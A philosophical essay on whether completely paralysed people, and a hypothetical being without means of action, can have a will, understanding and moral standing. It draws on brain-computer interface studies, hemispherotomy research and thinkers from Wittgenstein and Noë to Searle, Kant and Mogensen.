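It is less certain that he had lost all voluntary movement. His eye movements for "yes" and "no" still differed slightly when the researchers averaged tens of trials, though not reliably enough for him or his family to use. The researchers say that more sensitive measurements might reveal some control.

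His messages are much better evidence of a will than a scan of someone imagining tennis. Nobody prompted him to ask for goulash. He set his own ends, complained when people didn't meet them, and criticised the means he had for pursuing them. But he had a different illness from the patients in the scanner studies, so his case can't show that Klein is wrong about them.

### Whether goals fade when nothing follows

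Before this study, there was a more troubling explanation for why brain-computer interfaces failed in the complete locked-in state. In 2008 Andrea Kübler and Birbaumer reviewed the results of 35 severely paralysed people, most with ALS, who had trained with such interfaces. None of the seven who were completely locked in could answer even yes-or-no questions. Among the other 28, the more severely paralysed did no worse than the rest.

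So the difficulty seemed to begin only when all movement was gone. Kübler and Birbaumer suggested that goal-directed thinking itself might then die out. They based this on a familiar finding about learning, called *extinction*. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food gradually gives up if the food stops. A completely paralysed man who wants his arm moved may form that thought hundreds of times without anything happening. A nurse may eventually move his arm, but not because he wanted it. On this hypothesis, his habit of forming such goals would weaken just as the rat's habit of pressing the lever does.

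*Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* gives a more detailed model of the same kind. It describes learned behaviour as links between a stimulus, a response and an effect, and proposes that the actual effect may also change the person's internal state. If so, a lack of effects could alter what people want or intend, as well as what they do. In *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, Birbaumer (2024) still defends a motor theory of thinking, and argues that it may explain when interfaces succeed or fail if it is combined with learning theory.

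If the hypothesis is true, agency in itself depends on agency for others, at least over time. The motionless patient would keep her will for a while after her stroke but gradually lose it unless somebody gave her a way to affect things.

Even as a theory of learning, this needs qualifying. Extinction doesn't normally erase what an animal has learned, and a rat soon starts pressing the lever again when the food returns. A patient might therefore stop forming outward goals and still be able to form them. Inner goals should also last longer than outward ones, because a motionless patient can still achieve some of them, such as recalling a poem.

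How doctors identify the condition is also a problem. Chaudhary and colleagues note that the complete locked-in state has no universally accepted clinical definition, and that in practice doctors diagnose it when a person has no means of communication. A study of people selected because nobody can communicate with them may therefore find that communication is very difficult. The failures also have other possible causes. Some people with ALS develop a form of dementia, many have disturbed sleep, and the equipment may have recorded the wrong signals.

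*Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* provides some evidence against the hypothesis that the loss of movement by itself ends goal-directed thought. For 27 months, three people with late-stage ALS used an interface that displayed flickering green and blue lights and detected the brain's response to them. All three controlled it reliably, with a median accuracy of 83.3%. One became completely locked in during the study but could still operate the interface and answer yes-or-no questions.

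However, this patient could use the interface before losing the last movement, so his or her choices never stopped having effects. The man with the implant had no reliable way to affect his surroundings for a time, but only from February 2019 until that summer. If goals take years to fade, his would not have had time to. Neither case tests what Kübler and Birbaumer feared most, a long period in which nothing the person wants makes any difference.

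Tavalaro's case tests it better. For six years nobody responded to what she wanted, yet she answered Kraat at once. But she could still move her eyes to look at one thing instead of another, so her choices affected at least what she saw. The man who answered Monti's questions had been injured about five years earlier, and his doctors had found no sign of voluntary behaviour. He could still follow a complicated instruction, though this shows only that he could adopt a goal someone gave him.

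In the 2024 study, 28% of unresponsive patients tested at least four weeks after their injury passed the test, compared with 17% of those tested sooner. If willing faded quickly when it had no effect, one might expect the opposite. But recovery from the injury could hide a gradual loss of will, and patients with no prospect of recovering may have died before anyone could test them. The evidence therefore counts strongly against the claim that complete paralysis soon destroys the will, but less strongly against the claim that many years of having no effect would do so.

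### Whether an interface gives agency or reveals it

The man with the implant could ask for soup in July 2019 but not in March. Either the interface gave him agency or it revealed agency he already had. Young argues that we can't assess what such devices produce without a theory of what makes something an action. He calls the missing element the "action-making ingredient" and asks whether and how an interface's output differs from ordinary action.

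*Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) argues that present interfaces don't allow intentional physical action. On the causal theory, for example, a physical action is a bodily movement caused in the right way by the person's intentions. The man's tone isn't a movement of his body, so on this definition he performs no physical action when he raises it, though he may still be acting. *Prostheses for the will* suggests that he is, because the user's mental act of forming an intention and carrying it out moves the cursor or robotic arm.

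Cases are difficult when a device moves without the user quite meaning it to. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* asks whether every movement that an interface produces is the user's intentional action. It begins with Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, who can move chess pieces on a screen without using his body. The paper applies two conditions from Mele's theory: the user's intention must accurately represent the movement, and the user must guide how it happens.

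The man with the implant seems to meet both. He intends to raise the tone, and it rises. He doesn't represent which nerve cells have to fire faster, but neither does a healthy woman when she raises her arm. The device also updates the tone every quarter of a second, so he can hear whether he is succeeding and adjust.

Suppose instead that, while he was idly thinking about dinner, a device detected which soup he would enjoy and printed "goulash". It would reveal a desire, but he wouldn't have asked for anything. A device can therefore give other people access to someone's mind without giving that person a means of action. He has a means of action only if he can use the device on purpose and hold back when he prefers to say nothing.

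Since the implant passes this test, it gave the man an effector, and with it a specific ability to ask for things, which is agency for others in the terms used here. Vidal describes a similar view that Denise Dudzinski draws from the memoir that Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor, dictated by blinking. She holds that autonomy depends on communication in which people recognise and respond to each other, as well as on having a will of one's own.

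Whether the implant also revealed agency in itself depends on whether he still had a will during the first 86 days, when the researchers found no signal that corresponded to what he was trying to do. He changed the tone at his first attempt, before any practice, which suggests that he had been willing all along and that the researchers had been looking for the wrong signals. This explanation is more likely than the one a defender of the fading hypothesis could give, that he had stopped willing and the training restored his will. His family also recognised him in the messages. He wrote to his son and chose his own music, and these concerns couldn't have come from the interface.

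Even if his will was not new, controlling the tone was a new skill that he had to learn. The interface also gave him something to succeed at, which may have led him to form intentions he would not otherwise have formed, such as improving the spelling program. It could therefore reveal some of his decisions, allow him to carry out others, and lead him to make new ones.

### Islands of awareness

All these people could still hear, so researchers could give them instructions and ask them questions. In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether a system could be conscious without even this sensory contact with the world. They used the term *islands of awareness* for streams of consciousness that aren't shaped by sensory input from the outside world or the body and can't be expressed in movement.

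They discussed three candidates. The first is a brain that scientists keep working outside the body. The second is a cerebral organoid, a small piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The third is brain tissue disconnected by a *hemispherotomy*, an operation sometimes used to treat severe childhood epilepsy. Surgeons cut the connections between a diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, and the rest of the brain, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The child remains conscious through the other hemisphere, but can't report on anything that happens in the disconnected one.

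Researchers can't ask the disconnected cortex to imagine tennis, because it can't hear the request, so they can only compare its activity with activity in people whose state they know. Early scans suggested that it might be conscious to some degree. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found a lower level of consciousness in the isolated hemisphere but no clear evidence that consciousness was absent. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* reports that regions in a network usually active at rest were still working together. But Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* that such networks can also persist in coma, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep.

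Colombo and colleagues, who include Bayne, Seth and Massimini, used EEG instead. They studied ten children before surgery and again at least six months afterwards, while the children were awake. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. The researchers measured how steeply the power of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises. If P is the power at frequency f, then over the range they studied, roughly:

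log P = a + b log f

The slope b is called the *spectral exponent*. It is normally negative, and the more negative it is, the more slow waves dominate. It becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, but stays closer to its waking value in people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious although they can hardly move.

After surgery, the exponent in the disconnected cortex became more negative in all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the exponent on the connected side resembled wakefulness, while on the disconnected side it fell between the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep, even though the children were awake. In some cases, this was nearly three years after the operation.

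The researchers conclude, provisionally, that awareness in the disconnected cortex is absent or reduced. Slow waves don't rule out awareness, since people woken from deep sleep sometimes report experiences. The diseased cortex was also unusual before the operation, when its exponent resembled that of light sleep. And measures that work for whole brains may be less reliable for a disconnected part of one. But the results make it less likely that these children have a second stream of waking consciousness that nobody can reach.

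Even if the disconnected cortex has experiences, it might not be an agent. Its experiences could be like a dream, in which images follow one another without anything directing them. To have agency in itself, it would also have to steer its thinking, and the recordings provide no evidence of that.

### People who once acted

Everyone in the scanner and implant studies had moved normally for years. When Owen's patient imagined walking through her home, she could draw on memories of living there. The man with the implant had spelled German words since childhood, and he already knew the spelling program from using it with his eyes. The studies therefore show that a will can outlast the means of action, at least for some time, but not that one could develop without them.

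The children's disconnected hemispheres are a little closer to a being with no means of action. In six of the ten children, the damage dated from around birth, so the affected cortex may never have controlled much movement. But it was connected to a body and to the other hemisphere for at least two years before surgery, so whatever it could do may have depended on those connections. Organoids have never had a body, but nobody has evidence that they want or decide anything, and researchers have few ways to find out.

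If an instrument allowed a being without effectors to spell out an answer, the answer could show that the being was now able to decide. It would be much less clear whether the being had made decisions before anyone attached the instrument. The same doubt arises about the implant patient's first 86 days, but his family could point to more than thirty years in which he had plainly made his own decisions.

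## Whether understanding requires the ability to act

The motionless patient has to understand what her brother tells her about the houses in order to prefer one to another. The being without effectors can't work on a proof unless it has some idea of what counts as one. If understanding required the power to act, neither could have a will, because neither would understand anything well enough to make a decision about it.

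Someone who says that understanding requires action could mean one of three things:

- *The ability claim:* to understand something is to be able to do certain things.
- *The acquisition claim:* creatures come to understand the world by acting on it.
- *The expression claim:* a creature understands something only if it can show this in outward action now.

Of the three claims, only the expression claim would rule out the patient's understanding. The acquisition claim, if it has no exceptions, would also rule out understanding in the being without effectors. There are good arguments for the first two claims, but neither of them entails the third.

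### Knowing how to go on

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines one man writing down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another tries to work out the rule (section 151). Suddenly the second man says that he can go on. He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, or noticed that the gaps between the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just thought "that's easy" and written 41. Wittgenstein argues that none of these experiences is the understanding itself, since someone could think of the formula without knowing how to use it. He compares understanding to an ability and to the mastery of a technique.

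Ryle held a similar view in *The Concept of Mind*. He distinguished *knowing how* to do something from *knowing that* something is the case, and denied that the first is a form of the second. Someone can recite every rule of chess and still play badly, and a good player may be unable to say what makes her moves good. Ryle also gave a regress argument, much like his argument against acts of will. If people had to consult a fact about how to act before they could act intelligently, they would need to consult another fact first, because consulting facts can also be done intelligently or stupidly, and so on without end.

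Wittgenstein and Ryle can accept that understanding a sentence isn't something one does. They hold that someone who understands a sentence can do other things, such as answer it, translate it or notice that it contradicts the one before. A person can notice a contradiction without showing it. The man in Wittgenstein's example could have thought of 41 without writing it down, and so could the motionless patient if a nurse read the numbers aloud. The patient can therefore have the abilities they describe even though nobody sees her use them.

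Wittgenstein also wrote that an inner process "stands in need of outward criteria" (section 580), which may seem to support the expression claim. People learn the word "understand" by seeing how others respond to what they hear, and the word would have no use if nobody ever responded. But this doesn't mean everyone who understands something must be able to respond at the time. The patient's brother knows what it is for her to understand him, because she has answered him thousands of times. Nobody has such experience of the being without effectors, so it is much harder to say what its understanding would consist of.

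### The pianist who has lost her arms

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction in *Knowing How* (2001). In one of their examples, a master pianist loses both arms in a car accident. They say she still knows how to play but is no longer able to, so knowing how to do something can't be the same as being able to do it.

Stanley and Williamson think that knowing how to do something is knowledge of a fact. Someone who knows where the station is knows, of some place, that the station is there. In the same way, a pianist who knows how to play a scale knows, of some way of moving her fingers, that this is a way for her to play it. Stanley and Williamson answer Ryle's regress by pointing out that people can use a fact without first thinking about it. A woman who turns a doorknob and walks out shows that she knows the knob opens the door, even if she is thinking about something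 else.

A man could point to a film of a cyclist and know that *that* is a way for him to keep his balance, without knowing how to ride. Stanley and Williamson reply that knowing how also requires him to think of that way under what they call a practical mode of presentation. Critics suspect that this requirement is just ability under another name. If thinking of a way of cycling "practically" just means being ready to cycle that way, then knowing how to cycle is a kind of ability, as Ryle held.

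A follower of Ryle can say that the pianist has kept a general ability and lost only the specific one, like the tennis player without a racquet. Arms are harder to replace than racquets, but Schlosser points out that the *causal basis* of a disposition, meaning the property that explains why a thing has it, may lie in only one part of the thing. A wine glass is fragile even if its thick base isn't. Much of what made the woman a pianist was in her brain and not in her arms, though she had also trained her hands and would have a lot to relearn if surgeons gave her somebody else's. So perhaps she has kept most of an ability, and this is what people mean when they say that she still knows how to play.

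Both sides agree that she knows how to play but can't play. They disagree about whether she has kept an ability or knowledge of a fact. If she has kept an ability, it is one she can have without being able to play now. If she has kept knowledge of a fact, it was never an ability. Either way, the expression claim is false, at least if it means that she must be able to show her understanding by playing.

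A pianist who can no longer play can still show that she understands a piece. When a pupil stumbles over a run, she can tell him to start it with his thumb. Suppose she then has a stroke and can't move or speak. When the piece comes on the ward radio, she waits for the difficult run, hears that the performer has rushed it, and imagines how she would have fingered it. It would be strange to say that she stopped understanding the music when she lost the ability to speak.

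She might stop understanding it later. After twenty years without playing, she may imagine the fingering incorrectly, just as people forget languages they no longer speak. Outward practice helps preserve what someone knows, and acting on goals may help preserve them too, if the hypothesis that goals fade when nothing follows from them is right. But even if she forgets how to play, she knew how on the day after the accident.

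### Learning by moving

The best-known evidence for the acquisition claim comes from an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They reared kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day that the kittens spent in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and a system of levers carried the other along the same path. Both therefore saw much the same things, but only one changed its view by walking.

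The researchers then tested the kittens on a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while those that had only ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that animals have to move themselves to develop normal visual skills.

In 1970 Hein and colleagues covered kittens' eyes in turn, so that each kitten saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. Each kitten passed the test on the cliff when it could use only the eye it had walked with, and failed when it could use only the other. This makes it unlikely that riding had simply made the kittens afraid to move or less intelligent. It also suggests that walking taught them something quite specific. A kitten that fails with one eye hasn't yet learned to use what that eye sees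 to guide its legs, but it doesn't lack a general understanding of drops.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the carried kittens might have paid less attention. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, and these kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow side without walking. Kittens that had similar light but nothing interesting to look at did not. Held had also found that people wearing distorting prisms adapted if they walked about but not if somebody pushed them in a wheelchair. Later studies found that people could adapt while somebody else moved them, or even without moving, and by the late 1970s the usual view was that self-movement helps but isn't essential.

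The kittens watching cars weren't completely passive, since they could still follow the cars with their eyes and heads. Hein later suggested that eye movements might be the innate link on which the development of all visually guided movement depends. So the experiments don't show what a kitten that had never moved at all could learn. Such a kitten couldn't take the test either, because passing requires stepping onto the right side.

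Even if every creature had to learn by moving, it wouldn't follow that it must still be able to move to understand what it has learned. A woman who learned Latin from her grandfather still knows Latin after his death. The motionless patient learned about distances by crawling, walking and reaching, so even if moving is the only way to learn about them, she could still understand what her brother means when he says that one of the houses is far from the station.

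### Seeing as knowing what would happen if one moved

A stronger theory holds that movement is part of perceiving itself, not only of learning to perceive. In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) argues that perceiving something means using a practical grasp of how sensations change with movement. For example, things look larger as one walks towards them, and sounds get louder. His model is a blind person who learns the layout of a room from what she feels as she moves around it with a cane. Noë thinks that all perception is like touch in this respect.

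*Defending Noë's Enactive Theory of Perception* (Keefer, 2009) explains the theory with one of Noë's examples. Someone looking at a tomato sees only its front but experiences the whole tomato as round. According to Noë, this is because she implicitly knows what she would see if she moved around it. He doesn't think she knows this as a list of facts, because she would need infinitely many of them, about how much more of the tomato comes into view with each small step. He sides with Ryle here, though Stanley and Williamson might answer that she needs to know only one fact, that *this* is how the view changes.

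Noë supports the theory with cases of what he calls *experiential blindness*, in which people have visual sensations but can't see properly. When the bandages came off after cataract surgery, one man saw only a blur. He realised that it must be a face because a voice came from it. A critic can reply that after a lifetime of blindness the man's visual system may not have been working normally. Noë grants that the objection has some force and turns to people wearing distorting goggles, whose eyes and brains are healthy. One of them saw walls lean over and the road arch like a wave whenever he moved his head. Wearers can come to see normally again if they explore their surroundings, but the confusion returns for a while when they take the goggles off.

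Aizawa has been Noë's most persistent critic. In *Understanding the embodiment of perception* (2006), he accepts that perception needs a body in the obvious sense that light and sound have to affect something before anyone can see or hear. But he thinks cases like these show at most that skills of movement help to *cause* perception, not that they are part of it. Keefer objects that Aizawa expects too much of the theory. It predicts only that people without the right skills will have disordered visual experience, which they do report, not that they will have none. This is a fair defence, but we would also expect disordered experience if the skills were only a cause. To decide between the two views, we would need to study people who can perceive but can't move.

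### Awake under a paralysing drug

Noë denies that his theory implies that paralysed people are blind. People who have lost the use of their arms and legs can still move their eyes and heads, and many get around in wheelchairs. More importantly, he says, they still understand how their sensations would change if they moved.

Aizawa (2010), in *Consciousness*, replies that losing the use of one's limbs isn't the same as being completely paralysed. He cites a 1993 study in which George Topulos and colleagues used a drug to completely paralyse awake volunteers, and reports from surgical patients who regained consciousness while still paralysed by such a drug and could later describe the experience. If perceiving were a kind of bodily activity, these people should have stopped perceiving when the drug took effect.

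Noë's best answer is that experience requires implicit knowledge of how movements would change one's sensations, whether or not one moves. Aizawa quotes him as writing in 2007 that neither he nor his collaborator Kevin O'Regan thinks experience requires action. Ten minutes after an injection blocks someone's muscles, she still knows what happens when she turns her head. Aizawa thinks Noë also makes the stronger claim in places, that perceivers must actually use their skills by moving, but considers the weaker claim the one Noë has argued for most fully.

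The drug studies are strong evidence against the stronger version. The weaker version is consistent with them, but only because it no longer implies the expression claim. On the weaker version, the motionless patient can perceive her brother's voice as coming from the left side of the bed because she knows how the sound would change if she turned towards it.

Noë does think that paralysed *eyes* would make a person blind. When researchers hold an image still on the retina, it fades from view within seconds, much as people stop feeling the clothes they are wearing. But the fading comes from how the receptors work and has little to do with skill. Anything that changes the image, such as an eye movement or a nurse walking past, should prevent it. Eye paralysis would also leave the patient's hearing intact, and the patient knows about the houses through hearing.

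The theory is a bigger problem for the being without effectors. Noë imagines a person who is deaf and blind and has no sense of where her limbs are, so that she can't control them at all. Part of the case is real. Ian Waterman, whom Cole studied, lost his sense of movement and position to an illness. He learned to control his body again by watching it, and would collapse if the lights went out. Noë doubts that his imaginary person would feel warmth *on her thigh* if someone pressed a warm spoon against it. He thinks she would just feel warmth, and perhaps guess that it had a cause.

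He may be right about touch and about where things are in relation to one's own body, but it doesn't follow that such a being would understand nothing. If it could hear, it might notice that footsteps usually get louder before a door opens, and come to expect it to open, although it influenced neither. The psychologist James Gibson thought that people could pick up the patterns that matter for perception even while something else moves them. Numbers depend even less on where anyone is standing, so the being might have only a confused idea of "behind" and still understand perfectly well why 17 times 24 is 408.

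### Embodiment without movement

Some defenders of the body's role in thinking believe that Noë gives up too much. Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015), in *Locked-in syndrome*, examine how theories that make the body essential to thought can account for people who can hardly move but think largely as they did before. They argue that a sensorimotor theory like Noë's either can't explain these people's thinking in terms of their bodies or implies that their bodies mattered only in the past, when they acquired their skills.

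They make the same criticism of *extended cognition*, the view that tools can form part of a person's mind, as a notebook might form part of someone's memory. Kyselo had already argued, in *Locked-in Syndrome and BCI* (2011), that this view doesn't explain what a brain-computer interface does for the sense of self of patients who communicate through it, because the view has no adequate account of what a self is.

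Kyselo and Di Paolo prefer *enactivism*, a theory that begins with living things. On this theory, a body is a system that keeps itself going, and thinking is *sense-making*, which is roughly dealing with the world in light of what matters to that system. (Noë also calls his theory enactive, but not all enactivists agree that it is.) Kyselo and Di Paolo say that being embodied means having certain forms of agency. People with locked-in syndrome are no objection to the theory, because they keep these forms of agency even when their bodies can no longer move.

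It isn't clear that the first part of this argument counts against Noë. The motionless patient's ability to think could depend on what their body did years ago, though that may be a disappointing result for a theory that was supposed to make the body central to thought.

The second part depends on which forms of agency survive paralysis. One candidate is the bodily self-regulation that counts as minimal agency. But a patient in a dreamless coma has this too, so it can't explain why the motionless patient understands what her brother says and the comatose patient doesn't. Another candidate is mental activity, such as attending to his voice or comparing the houses. This does distinguish the two patients, but someone who thought the mind was nothing but the brain could accept it, and the body would no longer have a special role.

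Enactivists have to combine the two to say something distinctive. They could say that the motionless patient understands her brother because she directs her attention, and that she can do this only because she is a living being with something at stake. Netland (2022) defends a related idea in *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception*. He argues that the sensorimotor theory doesn't adequately account for the meaning that things have for a perceiver, and that explaining this meaning requires thinking of the perceiver as a living body. For example, someone can know how the view of a dog will change as it comes nearer without finding the dog frightening.

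This version of enactivism makes a substantive claim, since it could turn out to be false. It implies that nothing without a life to maintain could understand anything, however well it seemed to reason. The motionless patient meets this condition, but the being without effectors would meet it only if it were alive. It is hard to see how it could be alive without ever doing anything to its surroundings, since even a bacterium takes in food and gets rid of waste.

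The argument for such a strong conclusion is incomplete, though. A being with nothing to lose plausibly couldn't find anything frightening, but it is less plausible that it couldn't see a mistake in a proof. Schlosser also argues that enactivists who want to explain thinking without any inner representations can't account for inner speech and mental imagery. When the patient silently recites a poem, she has nothing in her surroundings to engage with, so the words must be present to her in some other way. Noë, at least, can avoid this difficulty, because he accepts that the brain very likely contains representations.

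Kyselo and Di Paolo can accept that paralysed people understand things without giving up their theory, but only because it requires life rather than outward action. Requiring life needs a different defence from requiring action.

### The same dispute about machines

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) started a similar argument about computers. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, he follows the rules, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything just by running a program, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules.

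One response, the *robot reply*, is that the computer lacks contact with the world. If engineers put it inside a robot with a camera and legs, so that it could find a hamburger as well as produce the word, it would understand what "hamburger" meant. Searle answered that he could be inside the robot too. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would move the legs, but he wouldn't know this and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

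If Searle is right, being able to act isn't enough for understanding. It could still be necessary, but he didn't think so. In his view, understanding depends on what brains do, so the motionless patient, who has a brain, could understand.

Stevan Harnad gave the problem its usual name in 1990, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary that explains every word in more Chinese. She would go from one meaningless string to the next without ever reaching a meaning. Harnad proposed that some words must get their meaning from a capacity to recognise things through the senses. Once a system can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn what a zebra is from a description. He had in mind a robot that would sort and name real objects. But a being that could hear might also silently sort sounds into voices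 and footsteps, so his argument supports a need for senses better than a need for limbs.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies both arguments to language models. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, whereas a woman's thought that there is a dog in the yard means something to her. Keshet holds that the outputs of language models are like the thermometer's reading, because the models learn how words relate to other words, and without "sensorimotor or experiential interaction with the world" nothing could give those words a meaning for the model itself. Many models now also process pictures and sound, but Keshet replies that they still rely mostly on text, and cites studies from 2024 to 2026 in which models described things that weren't in the picture.

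Those studies show that models often make poor use of pictures, but not that a model must *act* to understand one. Keshet himself seems to leave room for a being that perceives without moving, since he allows for "experiential" interaction. His description of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn by predicting the next word of human-written texts and never learn from their own output. This is true of the first stage, in which a model is like the kitten that rode. But developers now put many models through a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers or computer code and the training adjusts it according to how well they work. In that respect it is more like the kitten that walked, although it learns mostly about text and code.

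Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, agree that language models lack a living body and the experience of moving one. They describe ChatGPT as "a library-that-talks", whose nearest equivalent to a body is its training text. But they point out that engineers have begun to use the same kind of network to control robots, which brings these systems closer to what critics who emphasize the body have long asked for. They thought it was too early to say how well this would work.

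Language models can continue Wittgenstein's series and explain the formula, so they pass the usual outward tests of understanding, yet people still disagree about whether they understand anything. The motionless patient passes no outward test, but if she is conscious and following the conversation, she undoubtedly understands it. Someone could consistently hold that outward performance is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. However, if what a language model lacks is words that mean something to it, as Keshet thinks, the patient already has that, and being able to answer her brother wouldn't make his words mean any more to her.

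A being that has never been able to act has no past experience of acting to rely on. If somebody gave it an arm, it might learn for the first time what "heavy" means. Searle would doubt that the arm alone could teach it this. Even if it could, the being might already have understood arithmetic without the arm.

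## Moral standing and responsibility without action

The motionless patient understands what people say around her and makes decisions. Whether she is an agent can affect how others should treat her and whether anyone can blame her. Philosophers call a being that others can wrong a *moral patient*, and a being that is answerable for what it does or wills a *moral agent*. ("Patient" here means the opposite of "agent", not someone receiving medical care.) A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, because it is wrong to hurt a baby but nobody blames it for crying.

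The motionless patient is clearly a moral patient, because she can feel pain, loneliness and boredom, and she would be one even if she had no agency. But if she is an agent, others may also owe her something they don't owe a baby, such as respect for her refusal of a treatment. And if a being with no means of action also had no feelings, its agency might be the only reason to think anyone could wrong it.

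### Dignity and giving oneself the law

Kant bases moral standing on a kind of agency. In the *Groundwork* he says that everything has either a price or a dignity (4:434). We can replace a thing that has a price with something of equal value, but nothing can replace a being that has dignity. He grounds this dignity in autonomy (4:436), the will's capacity to give itself the moral law. A rational being can ask whether everyone could act on its principle. If not, it can see for itself that it ought not to act on that principle, without a command or the threat of punishment.

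The motionless patient still has this capacity. She can wonder whether to lie to her brother if she recovers, see that she couldn't want everyone to lie when it suited them, and resolve to tell him the truth. Kant thought a good will keeps its full worth even when it achieves nothing. Her dignity depends even less on results, because it rests on having the capacity, however well she uses it.

It is harder to say what laws the being without effectors could give itself, since it can't lie to anyone, steal or break a promise. But Kant also believes in duties to oneself, including duties to develop one's talents (4:423) and not to deceive oneself (6:430), and even claims that without them there would be no duties at all (6:417). The being might notice, for example, that it had skipped a step because it wanted a proof to work, and make it a principle to check such steps in future. So a being could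 have dignity in Kant's sense without being able to affect anyone else.

Kant says that beings without reason have only relative worth, as means (4:428), and he objects to cruelty to animals mainly because it makes people less sensitive to human suffering (6:443). But kicking a dog seems to wrong the dog, so the capacity for self-legislation may be enough for moral standing but is probably not necessary for it.

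### Reader on being acted upon

Reader (2007), in *The Other Side of Agency*, thinks philosophers pay too much attention to agency. She argues that they assume, without defending it, that persons are agents, and so treat anyone who is passive, helpless or dependent as less than a full person. She calls this the *agential conception*. One of her examples is Kant's definition of moral personality as the freedom of a rational being under moral laws.

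According to Reader, this conception emphasises acting, being able to act, choosing freely and being independent. She argues that each comes with its opposite. A woman who lifts a cup feels its weight, and if the cup offered no resistance, she wouldn't be lifting it. Anyone who can lift objects can also be stopped by a wall. A mother who chooses a school has to choose from the schools on offer. Even the most independent adult needs air and food, and once needed somebody to bring her up. She concludes that being acted upon is as central to being a person as acting is.

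These examples don't establish that conclusion by themselves. Acting may require being acted upon, but the sea acts on stones too, and they aren't persons. Reader replies that someone who is acted upon doesn't become an object. A swimmer who lets a wave carry her ashore is still a subject who thinks and feels. That is true, but it suggests that she differs from driftwood because she is a subject, not because the wave acts on her.

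Reader claims that what people undergo may define them as much as what they do, though she isn't offering a test for who counts as a person. This is a good reply to Hegel's idea that a person is the series of his actions, which would make the motionless patient's years of paralysis an empty period in her life. Reader discusses women who can neither fight nor escape a violent man. They endure the violence, protect the people near them as well as they can, and learn things about him that outsiders don't know. She denies that endurance is action but considers it a difficult and courageous way of being a person.

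Some of what Reader describes looks like action, such as protecting others and trying to make the man stop. In a footnote, she also counts thinking, judging, intending and willing as kinds of action. By that standard, the motionless patient acts when she recites a poem to herself to get through a painful procedure. The patient is therefore both an agent and someone acted upon, so her case can't show which matters more.

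A better test case is someone too confused by fever to form any intention, who is frightened and in pain. She can't direct even her own thoughts, yet it would be wrong to handle her roughly. Reader's view explains this better than the view that only agency matters. But Reader reports the philosopher Eva Kittay's objection that people in a passive position gain equality as citizens only when others recognise their agency. The two points are compatible, because a nurse can treat the motionless patient gently without considering that the patient might have made a decision about her own care.

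### Whether a person needs recognition

Some writers think recognition is part of what makes someone a person. *Attitudes towards Personhood in the Locked-in Syndrome* (2018) holds that other people ascribe personhood, and that people with locked-in syndrome gradually regain it as more people recognise them.

This seems to confuse two senses of "person". In one, being a person is a status that brings rights and that others can grant or refuse. In the other, a person is someone who has commitments of her own and tries to live by them. When doctors discuss a motionless patient in front of her as if she were a piece of equipment, they deny her that status. She feels humiliated because she is still a person in the second sense.

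A person also doesn't seem to need continual contact with others to remain a person. Tenzin Palmo, a Buddhist nun, lived in a Himalayan cave for twelve years and spent the last three in complete solitude. She had learned her values from other people, but she didn't stop being a person when she stopped seeing them. Her solitude was much easier to bear than the patient's because she could have left, but if personhood required continual recognition, she would have lost hers too.

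Questionnaires don't settle the matter either. Researchers have asked people with locked-in syndrome to show by blinking how much they agree with statements such as "I am still the same person". Someone who agrees may mean that her character hasn't changed, or only that she is the individual who had the stroke. Someone who disagrees may mean that the stroke has made her more patient.

Locked-in syndrome probably does not overturn the usual accounts of persons, which emphasise consciousness, self-consciousness and autonomy. People with the syndrome keep all three, though other people often fail to recognise them.

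### Autonomy without feeling

A being with no means of action might have a will but no feelings. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy could give such a being moral standing. He begins with Warren Quinn's distinction between two parts of morality. The *morality of humanity* is about promoting the welfare of others, including animals. The *morality of respect* is about letting rational agents direct their own lives, even unwisely.

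Mogensen imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She can decide what to do by reflecting on her reasons, and her judgements about what is worth doing are mostly sound. She is good at finding out about her world and her options, and nobody has bypassed her control over her own mind to implant her values. Mogensen thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, and none of it requires pleasure, pain or emotion. But he also thinks something can be good for a being only if it stirs some feeling in that being. So if Artemis has no feelings, she is autonomous but can't be better or worse off.

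Mogensen argues, partly from what people owe each other, that others could wrong a being even if it had no welfare. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if she needs the protein and avoids meat for moral reasons rather than for her own good. Mogensen infers that the duty to respect her choices doesn't depend on concern for her welfare, so it could also apply to a being with no welfare.

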